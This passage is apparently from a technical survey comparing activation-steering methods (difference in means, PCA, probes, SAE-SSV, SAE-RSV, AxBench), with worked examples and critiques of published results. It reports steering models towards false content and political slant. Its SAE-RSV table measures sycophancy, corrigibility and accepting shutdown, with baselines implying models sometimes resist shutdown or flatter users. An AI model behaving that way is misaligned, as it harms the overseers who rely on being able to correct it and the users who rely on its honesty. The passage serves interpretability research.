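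The probes select the heads, and the direction θ can be either the probe's weights or the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers. Li and colleagues compared these with a random direction and with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which finds a direction from pairs of answers without knowing which is true. They used labels only to choose the sign of the CCS direction. The table gives the share of answers that were both truthful and informative at the best coefficient they found for each direction. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of the steered model's perplexity on ordinary web text, so it measures how much steering disturbs normal prediction.

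| Direction | α | Truthful and informative | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 2.16 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 2.19 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 2.21 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 2.21 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 2.41 |

Difference in means had by far the largest effect, but it also raised perplexity the most, by 28%, compared with 5% for the probe weights. The probe gained fewer points, but more per unit of added cross-entropy. Without trade-off curves, we can't tell which direction works better at the same perplexity. The probe used labels but barely outperformed CCS, so labels alone don't guarantee a strong effect.

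The choice of where to steer affected text quality even more. Li and colleagues also trained one probe on all the heads together and steered the same total number of entries, but chose the individual entries with the largest probe weights. This scored 39.2%, not far below steering whole heads, but cross-entropy rose to 4.01.

On Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 55.6% to 88.6%. The product of the truthful and informative shares rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%, so the informative share must have fallen from about 93% to 84%. The steered model more often avoided falsehoods by declining to answer, and its perplexity on web text doubled.

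### The main direction of variation

*Representation Engineering* presents a method that uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead of averaging. To find a direction for a concept, Zou and colleagues insert each text into a template with a question about how much of the concept the text contains, and record the activation at the last token. They pair the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and rescale every difference to length one. The first principal component of these differences is the vector. For a behaviour such as honesty, they instead run the same text once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.

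The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because v and −v describe the same line. Zou and colleagues use labelled examples to choose the sign and, in some experiments, the layer. They don't need labels to find the line itself, but a user still needs a few to tell which direction along it increases honesty.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Adding the honesty vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 Chat 13B from 35.9% to 42.4%, compared with 38.8% for their variant of activation addition. The best result, 54.0%, came from computing a new vector for each input by running it with both a truthful and an untruthful instruction, which takes more than three times the computation. The gap suggests that a single fixed vector misses much of the possible gain. These figures don't measure text quality, because the model only ranked given answers.

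In another experiment, Zou and colleagues compared ways of finding a direction that represents how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, classified held-out examples best but had little or no effect on the model's writing. PCA had a strong effect even though it found the direction without labels. Difference in means did best overall and, as in the truthfulness experiment, had a stronger effect than the probe.

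### Why the directions disagree

A small example shows how methods can produce different vectors from the same data. Suppose activations have two entries, the first for politeness and the second for topic. Two polite texts have activations (1, 5) and (1, −5), and two rude texts have (−1, 5) and (−1, −5). The topic entry varies far more than the politeness entry, but it takes the same values in both groups.

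The polite activations average (1, 0) and the rude ones average (−1, 0), so difference in means gives (2, 0), which changes only politeness. PCA on the four activations gives (0, 1), the direction of greatest variation, which changes only the topic.

Subtracting within pairs can fix this, but only if the pairs match. Pairing each polite text with the rude text on the same topic gives a difference of (2, 0) both times, so the topic cancels out. Random pairs also produce differences such as (0, 10) and (2, −10), which are still mostly about topic, so PCA returns (0, 1) again. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough, but that runs on small samples occasionally do much worse because PCA picks up a superficial feature. Difference in means is less sensitive to pairing. The differences average (2, 0) however the polite texts are paired with the rude ones, as long as each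 text appears once.

An implementation detail can also make PCA miss the desired direction. Standard PCA first subtracts the average of its inputs, a step called centring. If every difference runs from rude to polite, their average is the desired direction, and centring removes it. In the example, both differences become (0, 0), so no main direction exists. With slightly imperfect pairs, whose differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). PCA then returns the direction in which the pairs differ instead of the one they share.

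There are two common ways round this:

- For behaviours, *Representation Engineering* reverses the sign of every other difference. The inputs become (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which already average to zero, so centring does no harm and PCA finds the politeness direction.
- *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a version that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members. A matched pair becomes (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the same result. The software then compares the average projections of positive and negative examples on the vector, and reverses the vector if the negatives score higher.

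*EasySteer* also offers PCA on the plain differences, which works or fails depending on whether the PCA routine centres them. Two papers can therefore report results for "PCA on paired differences" but use different calculations, one that works and one that doesn't.

Probes can give poor steering vectors for a different reason. In the four-point example, a probe would find the politeness direction. But suppose that each group forms a bell-shaped cloud, that the averages differ by (2, 0), and that within each cloud both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from the difference in means. The second entry contains no information about the group by itself, but it is correlated with the noise in the first, so the classifier can use it to cancel some of that noise and predict better. Steering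 with these weights, however, also lowers the second entry, even though its average is the same in both groups. Li and colleagues give a similar geometric explanation for the weak effect of their probe directions.

When there are no natural negative examples, mean-centring, a variant of difference in means, subtracts the average activation on ordinary text from the average on the target texts. This helps because activations often share a large common component. For example, if ordinary text averages (10, 0) and frightening stories average (11, 1), the two averages point in almost the same direction. Subtracting gives (1, 1), which is how the stories differ from ordinary text. That difference reflects that the texts are stories as well as that they are frightening, so the vector may also make the model write more stories. Using a matched set of cheerful stories in place of ordinary text would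 cancel that out.

### Comparing the vectors on the same data

Im and Li tested four ways of computing a vector on the same model, layer and examples, and argue that difference in means is the best choice in theory as well as in practice. Their proof that it minimises the squared error follows from a short calculation. Let d be the difference between the two activations in a pair, and d̄ the average of d over all pairs. For any steering vector v,

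average of ‖d − v‖² = average of ‖d − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄. The result concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee the largest change in the model's behaviour or the smallest loss of quality.

The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and seven behaviours, most of them the same as in the CAA experiments. Im and Li tuned each vector's multiplier for the multiple-choice questions, but used 1 and −1 throughout for written answers, which GPT-4 rated on how well they matched the behaviour. Averaging their results over the seven behaviours gives:

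| Vector | Matching letter, vector added | Matching letter, vector subtracted | Rating gap between adding and subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 71.1% | 22.6% | 1.09 |
| Linear classifier | 56.2% | 33.1% | 1.65 |
| PCA on paired differences | 53.0% | 41.5% | −0.05 |
| PCA on all activations | 53.0% | 44.8% | 0.24 |

On the multiple-choice questions, difference in means won for every behaviour in both directions. On the written answers, it won for four behaviours and the classifier for three, but the classifier had the higher average, mainly because it led by 7.58 points on corrigibility. Im and Li emphasise the number of wins, which favours difference in means. They did not score text quality.

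The poor results for PCA also call for caution. Im and Li label their PCA on paired differences as the method from *Representation Engineering*, but they take every difference from negative to positive, whereas the original alternates the signs. They note that the first component is undefined when all the differences are identical, which is true only if PCA centres them. Their version therefore discards the average difference, which alternating signs can preserve.

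Another problem is that the vectors differed in length. Im and Li rescaled the PCA vectors to length one and the classifier's vector to the standard deviation along its direction, but did not rescale the difference in means. Their multipliers went no higher than 3, which may be too small to make up for this. For refusal, adding the vector from PCA on all activations gave an average probability of 64.9%, and subtracting it gave 63.7%, so it hardly affected the model. A plot of the corrigibility data supports their explanation that PCA found the wrong direction, because the positive and negative examples separate almost at right angles to the PCA vectors. But they say that the classifier's vector had a similar direction to the difference in means and was much too short, so a wider range of multipliers might have removed much of its disadvantage.

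Difference in means seems to be a strong default that needs less tuning, because it comes with a reasonable length and sign and doesn't depend on centring. There is much weaker evidence that it gives more control than a well-scaled classifier direction at equal text quality.

### What an average effect hides

A vector that raises the average probability of the target answer by 10 points might raise it by 30 points for 60% of prompts and lower it by 20 points for the other 40%. That 40% would matter a great deal to someone using the vector to prevent harmful behaviour.

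Im and Li tested for such an effect on the questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. Adding the difference in means lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. They attribute the drop to the difference in means being the shift that moves negative examples to where the positive ones are. If negatives sit at −1 and positives at 1, the vector is 2, and adding it to a positive example gives 3, where the model may not behave as intended.

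However, the size of these declines is doubtful. The decline for refusal was 34 points, so the average probability on these questions can't have been above 66% after steering. The average over all questions was 88%, which is possible only if these questions made up at most 37% of the test. But with the PCA vector that barely affected the model, accuracy was about 65%, which suggests that these questions made up nearly two thirds of the test. The two tests probably used different settings, or one of the tables contains an error.

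Li and colleagues print TruthfulQA answers that show how steering affected individual questions. Of 22 questions about superstitions, steering turned 8 false answers into true ones and no true answers into false ones. Of 17 questions about the weather, it corrected 5 answers, made 1 true answer false, and left 10 false.

Some of the corrections are not improvements. When asked which cities get more rain than Seattle, the unsteered model gave Seattle's rainfall and named New York and Miami, with figures for both. The reference answer also includes Miami. The steered model gave only Seattle's rainfall. This appears in the published list as a change from false to true, although steering removed the part that answered the question.

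Tan, Chanin and colleagues made the first systematic study of the problem in 2024. They found that the effect of CAA vectors varied greatly between inputs and was the opposite of what was intended for some. Braun identified two properties of the training activations that help predict which behaviours a vector will steer unreliably.

One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose one behaviour has differences of (2, 0) and (2, 0), and another has (2, 6) and (2, −6). Both have a mean difference of (2, 0), so their steering vectors are identical, but the agreement is 1 for the first behaviour and only 0.32 for the second. In Im and Li's calculation, the average of ‖d − d̄‖², which no fixed vector can reduce, is 0 for the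 first and 36 for the second.

The other property is separability, which is how little the positive and negative examples overlap along the steering vector. Suppose the group averages are 2 apart along this line and each group forms a bell curve. A cut halfway between the averages classifies about 98% of examples correctly if each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only about 60% if the standard deviation is 4. In the second case, moving a typical negative example by the full length of the vector puts it among many other negative examples, so there is little reason to expect its behaviour to change.

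Both properties come from activations already needed to compute the vector, so checking them takes little extra computation and can rule out an unpromising vector before the model generates any text. But they describe a behaviour as a whole, and even when a behaviour scores well on both, the vector can still have the wrong effect on some prompts. Finding those prompts requires recording the change for every prompt and reporting how often it was negative alongside the average.

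## A supervised vector in a sparse autoencoder's space: SAE-SSV

Difference in means uses labels only to sort the examples into two groups before averaging. SAE-SSV (sparse autoencoder supervised steering vectors), which He and colleagues published in 2025, also uses labels to select SAE features and to train the vector. In their tests, it had a higher success rate than four older methods on every model and task. The tests provide much less evidence about any loss of text quality, and they don't separate the effect of the SAE from that of the training.

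### From labelled texts to a trained vector

He and colleagues steered film reviews from negative to positive, political statements from left-leaning to right-leaning, and factual answers from true to false. For the reviews they had GPT-4o-mini write 10,000 texts, half of them positive. For the other two tasks they used existing sets of paired statements. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on the labelled texts, record the activations at one layer, and encode each as an SAE code z.
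2. Score every SAE feature by its F-statistic, the variance between the two groups divided by the variance within them, and keep the 128 features with the highest scores.
3. Train 50 linear classifiers on random subsets of the data, using only those 128 features, and average their weights.
4. Rank the features by the size of their average weight. For each number d, keep only the top d weights and measure how much better they align with the positive codes than with the negative ones. Choose the smallest d that gives the widest gap.
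5. Subtract the average negative code μ⁻ from the average positive code μ⁺, keep d entries and rescale the result. This is the starting vector.
6. Adjust those d entries by gradient training for 100 steps.

The F-statistic is higher for features that differ consistently between the groups. Suppose one feature averages 3 on positive reviews and 1 on negative ones, with a variance of 1 within each group, and another averages 6 and 4 with a variance of 25. The means differ by 2 in both cases, but the ratio of between-group to within-group variance is 1 for the first feature and 0.04 for the second. The classifiers only help decide which features to keep. Probe weights tend to point away from the direction that changes behaviour, but the vector avoids this problem because it starts from a difference in means.

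As He and colleagues describe the procedure, step 2 fixes the 128 features before step 3 begins, so the number of classifiers couldn't have changed which features were selected. They nevertheless present it as a sign of stability that the same 128 ranked highest whether they trained 1 classifier or 50. Training more classifiers did make the importance scores within the 128 less variable.

During generation, the method adds αv to the code at every token and decodes the result. An SAE decoder is linear, so this has the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the reconstructed activation, namely the sum of the selected decoder vectors, each multiplied by its weight in v. SAE-SSV is therefore ordinary steering with a restriction on v, which has to be a combination of at most 128 decoder vectors. (Replacing the activation with its reconstruction also introduces an error of its own.)

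The restriction lets us read what the vector contains. For sentiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest weight is −6.76, on a feature described as "Negative sentiments towards characters in movies". The feature with the second-largest weight also concerns criticism, but the top ten include punctuation and legal injunctions. For false answers on the same model, a misinformation feature ranks second, behind punctuation and just ahead of dental health and botanical terms. Some of these descriptions may be wrong, and some of the features may reflect quirks of the training texts that have little to do with truth.

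### What the training loss rewards

In training, He and colleagues take the code z of a negative example, add v to get z′, and feed the decoded result back into the model. With the weights they report, the loss is

L = ‖z′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖z′ − μ⁻‖² + 0.5 L_LM + 0.01 ‖v‖₁

The first two terms are the attribute part of the loss and reward codes close to the positive average and far from the negative one. L_LM is a language-modelling loss that penalises degraded text, and the last term discourages large weights.

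He and colleagues don't analyse this loss further, but a short calculation shows that the attribute part behaves in an unexpected way. Expanding the squares gives

‖z′ − μ⁺‖² = ‖z′‖² − 2z′·μ⁺ + ‖μ⁺‖²

‖z′ − μ⁻‖² = ‖z′‖² − 2z′·μ⁻ + ‖μ⁻‖²

and subtracting the second line from the first cancels ‖z′‖²:

‖z′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖z′ − μ⁻‖² = −2z′·(μ⁺ − μ⁻) + constant

Since z′ = z + v, the gradient with respect to v is −2(μ⁺ − μ⁻) for every example throughout training. The attribute part therefore pushes v along the difference in means and has no minimum. In one dimension, with μ⁻ = −1 and μ⁺ = 1, the attribute part equals −4z′, which is 4 at the negative average, −4 at the positive average, and −40 at z′ = 10, far beyond any ordinary positive example. The first term alone would stop the push near the positive average, but subtracting the second term removes that stopping point.

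The language-modelling term is the only part of the loss that can hold back a long vector. The sparsity term pulls each weight towards zero with a constant force of 0.01, while the attribute term pushes with twice the difference between the two averages, so the sparsity term is stronger only for features whose averages differ by less than 0.005. The limit of 100 steps also restricts the vector's length. With plain gradient descent at the paper's learning rate of 0.05, the attribute term would move v by ten times the difference in averages over those 100 steps.

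This analysis predicts that training without the language-modelling term should mostly make the starting vector longer, with little change in its direction, and so break a lot of text. He and colleagues' ablation, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time, fits that prediction. It covers sentiment on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Success | Original sentiment kept | Disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
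| No steering | 12.3% | 79.2% | 8.5% |
| Starting vector without training | 13.7% | 73.9% | 12.4% |
| Trained without the language-modelling term | 28.6% | 28.1% | 43.3% |
| Full method | 63.2% | 23.5% | 13.3% |

The last two versions removed the original sentiment from a similar share of outputs, 71.9% and 76.5%. Without the language-modelling term, 60% of those outputs were disordered, compared with 17% for the full method. The term seems to turn otherwise disordered outputs into successes.

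It may do so by limiting the push, changing its direction, or both. He and colleagues don't specify which text they compute L_LM on. If they use the positive reviews, the term also trains the vector to produce the wanted kind of text, and much of the success could come from that. If they use neutral or negative text, the term only protects the model's ordinary predictions.

The row without training is harder to interpret. He and colleagues normalise the starting vector, which would usually mean rescaling it to length one. The trained vector for this task has a length of about 9.3 from its ten largest weights alone. At the same coefficient, the untrained vector would then push far more weakly. Its success rate of 13.7%, barely above no steering, could mean that it points in a poor direction or that it is too short. A fair test would increase its coefficient until both scaled vectors had the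 same length.

### Success rates against four baselines

He and colleagues compared SAE-SSV with CAA, inference-time intervention (ITI) and two methods based on PCA. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output showed the target attribute. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Model and task | CAA | PCA on class differences | PCA on all activations | ITI | SAE-SSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
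| Llama 3.1 8B, positive sentiment | 45.6 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 41.1 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-leaning | 43.7 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 45.2 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false content | 28.7 | 16.2 | 14.9 | 31.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, positive sentiment | 39.6 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 41.2 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, right-leaning | 45.4 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, false content | 24.6 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
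| Gemma 2 9B, positive sentiment | 42.3 | 19.7 | 21.4 | 41.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, right-leaning | 39.3 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, false content | 19.8 | 9.2 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 27.2 |

SAE-SSV came first in all nine rows, beating the best baseline by an average of 11 points. It led by about 15 points or more on politics in every model, but by only 3 to 7 points on false content. The paper by He and colleagues gives no margins of error, so the smallest lead, 2.9 points over ITI on Llama, could be due to chance.

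The definition of success also varies by task. For sentiment and politics, the judge's instructions require the output to stay on topic and avoid repetition. For false content, they require only that the output contain something false, even if the error is unrelated to the question. A model that has started to ramble will make such errors anyway, so some of the success on this task may reflect damage to the text.

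All the baselines except PCA on all activations also use labels, so these results don't measure what supervision adds. SAE-SSV differs from CAA both in being restricted to selected SAE features and in being trained, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributes. Separating the two effects would require a vector trained directly in the residual stream with the same labels and a similar loss, which He and colleagues did not test.

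### Testing the claim of minimal degradation

He and colleagues report "minimal degradation in generation quality compared to existing methods" in their abstract. Their main evidence is the change in lexical diversity (MTLD) and token entropy relative to unsteered outputs. These measures detect repetition but not nonsense. Each cell in the table below gives the change in diversity, then the change in entropy, on Llama 3.1 8B.

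| Method | Positive sentiment | Right-leaning | False content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.35, −0.19 | −0.27, −0.16 | −0.72, −1.10 |
| PCA on class differences | −0.21, −0.13 | −0.22, −0.15 | −0.57, −0.47 |
| PCA on all activations | −0.25, −0.14 | −0.18, −0.11 | −0.61, −0.66 |
| ITI | −0.31, −0.27 | −0.34, −0.29 | −0.81, −0.89 |
| SAE-SSV | +0.09, −0.07 | +0.11, −0.04 | −0.31, −0.24 |

The two Gemma models show the same pattern. With SAE-SSV, diversity rose slightly on sentiment and politics and fell on false content. Entropy fell in all nine combinations of model and task in the paper's table, by 0.04 to 0.26, although He and colleagues write that both diversity and entropy often increase on the first two tasks. SAE-SSV still lost the least entropy of any method in every combination, though only by 0.01 for sentiment on Gemma 2 2B.

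The size of the diversity changes is hard to judge because He and colleagues don't give the unit. The entropy figures must be plain differences, since one is a fall of 1.10 and entropy can't drop by more than 100%. If the diversity figures are also plain differences, even the largest loss, 0.81, would be negligible, because the score is usually in the tens for ordinary English prose. If they are proportions, ITI removed most of the variety from Llama's false answers.

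The main table has no direct score for fluency or coherence. The best evidence on text quality is the disorder rate in the ablation, which full SAE-SSV raised from 8.5% to 13.3% while raising success by 51 points. The increase in disorder is small, but it covers one task on one model, and He and colleagues give no disorder rates for CAA or ITI.

It is also unclear how strong the steering was with each method. The appendix gives a range of coefficients for SAE-SSV, from 1 to 10, but its descriptions of the four baselines give none, and the paper doesn't specify which SAE-SSV coefficient produced the results in the main table. The two PCA methods usually changed the text less than CAA and ITI did and had lower success rates, which is what too small a coefficient would produce. CAA's large entropy loss on false content could come from too large a coefficient. Without trade-off curves, the table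 can't show which method gives more control for the same loss of quality.

The sample outputs suggest that the best coefficient depends on the task. A steered film review is half positive and half negative at α = 1, but coherent and full of praise at α = 10. When the goal is false content, raising α to 10 makes the answer worse without making it more false. The reply talks about the Statue of Liberty's jokes and then affirms the true statement it was supposed to contradict.

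### More disorder on new datasets

He and colleagues also applied their Llama vectors to two datasets not used in training, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and TruthfulQA. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the rise in disorder as a share of the fall in outputs that kept their original attribute.

| Test | Success | Original attribute kept | Disorder | Share of the shift that became disorder |
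|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, original dataset | 12.3% → 63.2% | 79.2% → 23.5% | 8.5% → 13.3% | 9% |
| Sentiment, Rotten Tomatoes | 20.2% → 37.8% | 63.1% → 33.5% | 16.7% → 28.7% | 41% |
| False content, TruthfulQA | 32.4% → 48.9% | 57.8% → 9.8% | 9.8% → 41.3% | 66% |

The vectors still had a strong effect on the new data, but a much larger share of that effect was damage to the text. On TruthfulQA, disorder rose by nearly two points for every one-point gain in success. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim of minimal degradation.

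One likely reason is that the training reviews varied little. The three negative reviews that He and colleagues print as sentiment prompts all complain about the plot, then the music or sound, then the cultural content. A vector fitted to such uniform texts may rely on features that work differently in reviews by real people. He and colleagues didn't test any baseline on the new datasets, so CAA vectors might transfer just as badly.

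### Using an SAE to clean a labelled vector

Two other methods from 2025 keep the simple difference in means and use an SAE to remove noise from it. SDCV (sparse autoencoder-denoised concept vectors) ranks features by how much their average activations differ between the two groups, relative to their spread. It keeps the top features, rebuilds every training activation from only those, adds back the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, and then computes a difference in means or trains a probe as usual. The difference-in-means version closely resembles SAE-SSV's starting vector.

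Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, re-implemented SDCV as a baseline for a new method, DESSIRT, which chooses features so that, after steering, each should fire about as often as it does in the target texts. The model had to ask a question about a given topic, and steering had to determine which of seven types of question it asked, such as one about causes or one about alternatives. Morise reports the highest success rate each method reached while its average score for fluency and format stayed above a threshold.

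On Gemma 2 9B, with a threshold of 4.9 out of 5, SDCV's success rate averaged 86% over the seven question types at layer 20 and 88% at layer 31. DESSIRT averaged 87% and 95%, and prompting averaged 82%. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a threshold of 4.5, SDCV did worse than DESSIRT on most types. SDCV succeeded 49% of the time on questions about evidence, compared with 85% for DESSIRT, but it did better on questions about scope, with 73% compared with 50%. DESSIRT had an extra setting to tune, which gave it more chances at a high score. Morise's question task had no plain difference in means as a baseline, so the results show that SDCV can steer well at high quality, but they don't show that the cleaning helps.

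The second method does have that baseline. SAE-RSV, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, is for cases with few labelled examples. It starts from a CAA vector computed from 50 pairs and finds the SAE features that are more active on the positive examples. GPT-4o-mini then reads the description of each feature and decides whether it has anything to do with the target behaviour. On average it rejected 104 features and kept fewer than 8. The method next searches the rest of the SAE for features with descriptions similar to the relevant ones, which added about 10 more. The final vector is

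v = α₁ v_CAA − α₂ v_noise + α₃ v_useful

where v_noise combines the rejected features and v_useful the added ones. This brings in a different kind of supervision. The added features rest on a language model's understanding of the behaviour, and the 50 pairs may contain no evidence for them at all.

Wang and colleagues tested SAE-SSV on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 50 open-ended questions per behaviour. They also fine-tuned the model on the same pairs with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights.

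| Behaviour | No steering | LoRA | CAA | SAE-RSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2% | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| Corrigibility | 88% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| Hallucination | 2% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 24% | 38% | 34% | 44% |
| Accepting shutdown | 72% | 80% | 78% | 88% |
| Average | 37.6% | 46.4% | 45.6% | 56.4% |

Removing the rejected features raised CAA's average to 49.2%, and adding the new ones raised it to 52.8%, so the additions helped more. The entropy of two- and three-word sequences was almost the same for CAA (7.13) and SAE-RSV (7.12), so SAE-RSV's text was not much more repetitive, but this entropy doesn't measure whether the answers made sense.

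The gain over CAA is 27 more successes in 250 answers, and some of it may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned four settings separately for each behaviour and describe a training set and a test set but no validation set. For corrigibility, they report results for 25 combinations of α₂ and α₃. The 98% in the main table is the best of these, and the average across all 25 is 90.4%, only slightly above the 88% without steering.

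Wang and colleagues put the answer letter in the user's message in their training texts, while the original CAA puts it in the model's reply. They found that their format steered much better. If their CAA baseline used the original format, part of SAE-RSV's lead comes from the change in format.

### Later comparisons

Later papers have adapted SAE-SSV or tested parts of the same idea on other tasks. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to make a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse disguised harmful requests, but the refusal rate rose only from 3.7% to 5.0%.

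*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) provides better evidence on what the SAE contributes. It compares CAA and probe vectors with vectors built from SAE features, using labels to select the features but no gradient training of the vector, and repeats each experiment with five random seeds. The table shows the sentiment results, with fluency measured by the variety of word sequences.

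| Vector | Llama 2 7B: success | Llama 2 7B: fluency | Gemma 2 2B: success | Gemma 2 2B: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2% | 4.43 | 38.5% | 4.65 |
| CAA | 45.0% | 4.37 | 42.5% | 4.52 |
| Linear probe | 47.6% | 4.30 | 44.8% | 4.53 |
| SAE features with the largest mean differences | 59.7% | 3.98 | 46.9% | 4.44 |
| SAE features most informative about the behaviour | 65.6% | 4.26 | 44.4% | 4.45 |

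Selecting SAE features helped clearly on Llama and a little on Gemma, with some loss of fluency in both. But when Liu and colleagues steered how Gemma resolved conflicts between its memory and the information in the prompt, CAA succeeded 60.3% of the time, slightly more often than any of the four standard ways of selecting features.

These untrained vectors had a much larger effect than the untrained one in SAE-SSV's ablation, which raised success by only 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues weight each feature by its average activation and don't describe rescaling the result to length one. The models and data differ, but this adds to the suspicion that the untrained vector in the ablation had little effect mainly because it was too short.

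Liu and colleagues also found a weakness in ranking features one by one, as SAE-SSV does with the F-statistic. They kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random choice from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets steered better than the original top 100. An SAE often splits one concept into several similar features, and some of these can rank low even though they steer well. When Liu and colleagues ranked features by mean difference, adding features with decoder vectors similar to those of the top-ranked ones raised success on Llama sentiment from 59.7% to 62.7%, with almost no change in fluency. Feature selection can matter a great deal in other tests too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised method to select and label features, which brought SAE steering close to LoRA on AxBench, where SAEs had previously done poorly.

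## AxBench: a shared test of supervised and unsupervised methods

The experiments described so far used different behaviours, data and tuning, so their results can't be combined to rank the methods. In January 2025 Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which tests every method with the same concepts, training examples, instructions and judge. Prompting did better on average than every steering vector, and vectors built from the same labelled examples scored very differently.

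### Concepts, examples and test

AxBench's concepts come from feature descriptions in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model.

Each concept has 144 training examples. For the 72 positive examples, GPT-4o-mini answered instructions and worked the concept into each answer. For the 72 negative examples, the Gemma model to be steered answered other instructions as it normally would. The same negative examples were used for all concepts to save money.

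The positive and negative examples therefore differ in more than the concept. Different models wrote them, and the positives all belong to one genre (text, code or mathematics), while the negatives are about 70% text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. Difference in means reflects all these differences, so for a programming concept it would point partly towards code in general and partly towards GPT-4o-mini's style.

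The instructions for generating the positive examples ask GPT-4o-mini for an answer related to the concept, even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent. A vector trained to make such answers more likely may make the steered model's answers less relevant, because its training examples were less relevant too.

The steered model answers ten ordinary user requests per concept from a collection called AlpacaEval, at each of 14 coefficients from 0.2 to 5. This makes 70,000 outputs for one method in one setting. GPT-4o-mini gives the three ratings that make up the harmonic-mean score. Half of the requests serve only to choose the coefficient, so each setting's average comes from 2,500 outputs. That is enough for a fairly precise average, but five outputs per concept are too few to measure any single concept well.

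### The trained vector and ReFT-r1

AxBench learns two of its vectors by gradient training on the positive responses. The simpler one, which Wu and colleagues call a supervised steering vector (SSV), uses the method described earlier for training on target responses. Training adds v to the activation hᵢ of every token i, with the coefficient fixed at 1, and adjusts v to raise the probability of the response that contains the concept. The loss has no term for detecting the concept.

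Wu and colleagues designed the other method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), to detect a concept and steer towards it with the same vector. It first gives every token a detection score,

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · v)

then averages the k highest scores in the text to get a strength m, and adds that multiple of v to every token:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + mv

The loss is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; h′) + β Σ aᵢ

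where the first sum covers the tokens yₜ of the response to the instruction x, and the second covers only the tokens outside the top k. Suppose that a text has five tokens with detection scores of 0, 6, 1, 4 and 0, and that k = 2. The two highest scores average 5, so training adds 5v to all five activations. The remaining scores add up to 1, so the penalty is β. The first part of the loss favours a v that makes the model write about the concept, and the second favours one that gives a high score to only a few tokens.

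Wu and colleagues use the trained ReFT-r1 vector like any other steering vector, adding αv and choosing α in the same way as for difference in means. Basing α on the detection scores would not work, because an answer that doesn't yet mention the concept would score low and so would barely be steered.

### Good detectors, poor steering vectors

AxBench tests detection separately, on labelled texts that the methods have not seen. A text's score is that of its highest-scoring token. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Some texts without the concept are deliberately chosen to be easy to mistake for texts with it. For a concept about river banks, one might be a text about bank loans.

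The table gives averages over the four settings. LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that trains an edit that depends on the current activation, rather than a fixed vector, and applies it at several layers.

| Method | Information about the concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | positive responses | not tested | 0.741 |
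| ReFT-r1 | labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA | positive responses | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained vector (SSV) | positive responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |

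Labels helped a lot with detection, but they did not by themselves make a vector steer well. Using them to choose the SAE feature raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered the steering score. How each method used the labels mattered more for steering. The linear probe, difference in means and ReFT-r1 all used them and detected concepts almost equally well, but their steering scores ranged from 0.098 to 0.543. An SAE feature chosen without labels steered better than the probe.

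A good detector might steer badly for several reasons. One, mentioned earlier for probes, is that the entries of an activation that reveal a concept may not be the ones that produce it. Suppose one entry is high when the text so far has mentioned bridges, and another makes the model more likely to mention them next. Both are high in texts about bridges, but if the first is less noisy, a probe might have weights of (0.95, 0.05). Steering with α = 4 then raises the first entry by 3.8 and the second by only 0.2. A large enough α would raise the second entry enough to affect the output, but it would also distort the first enormously.

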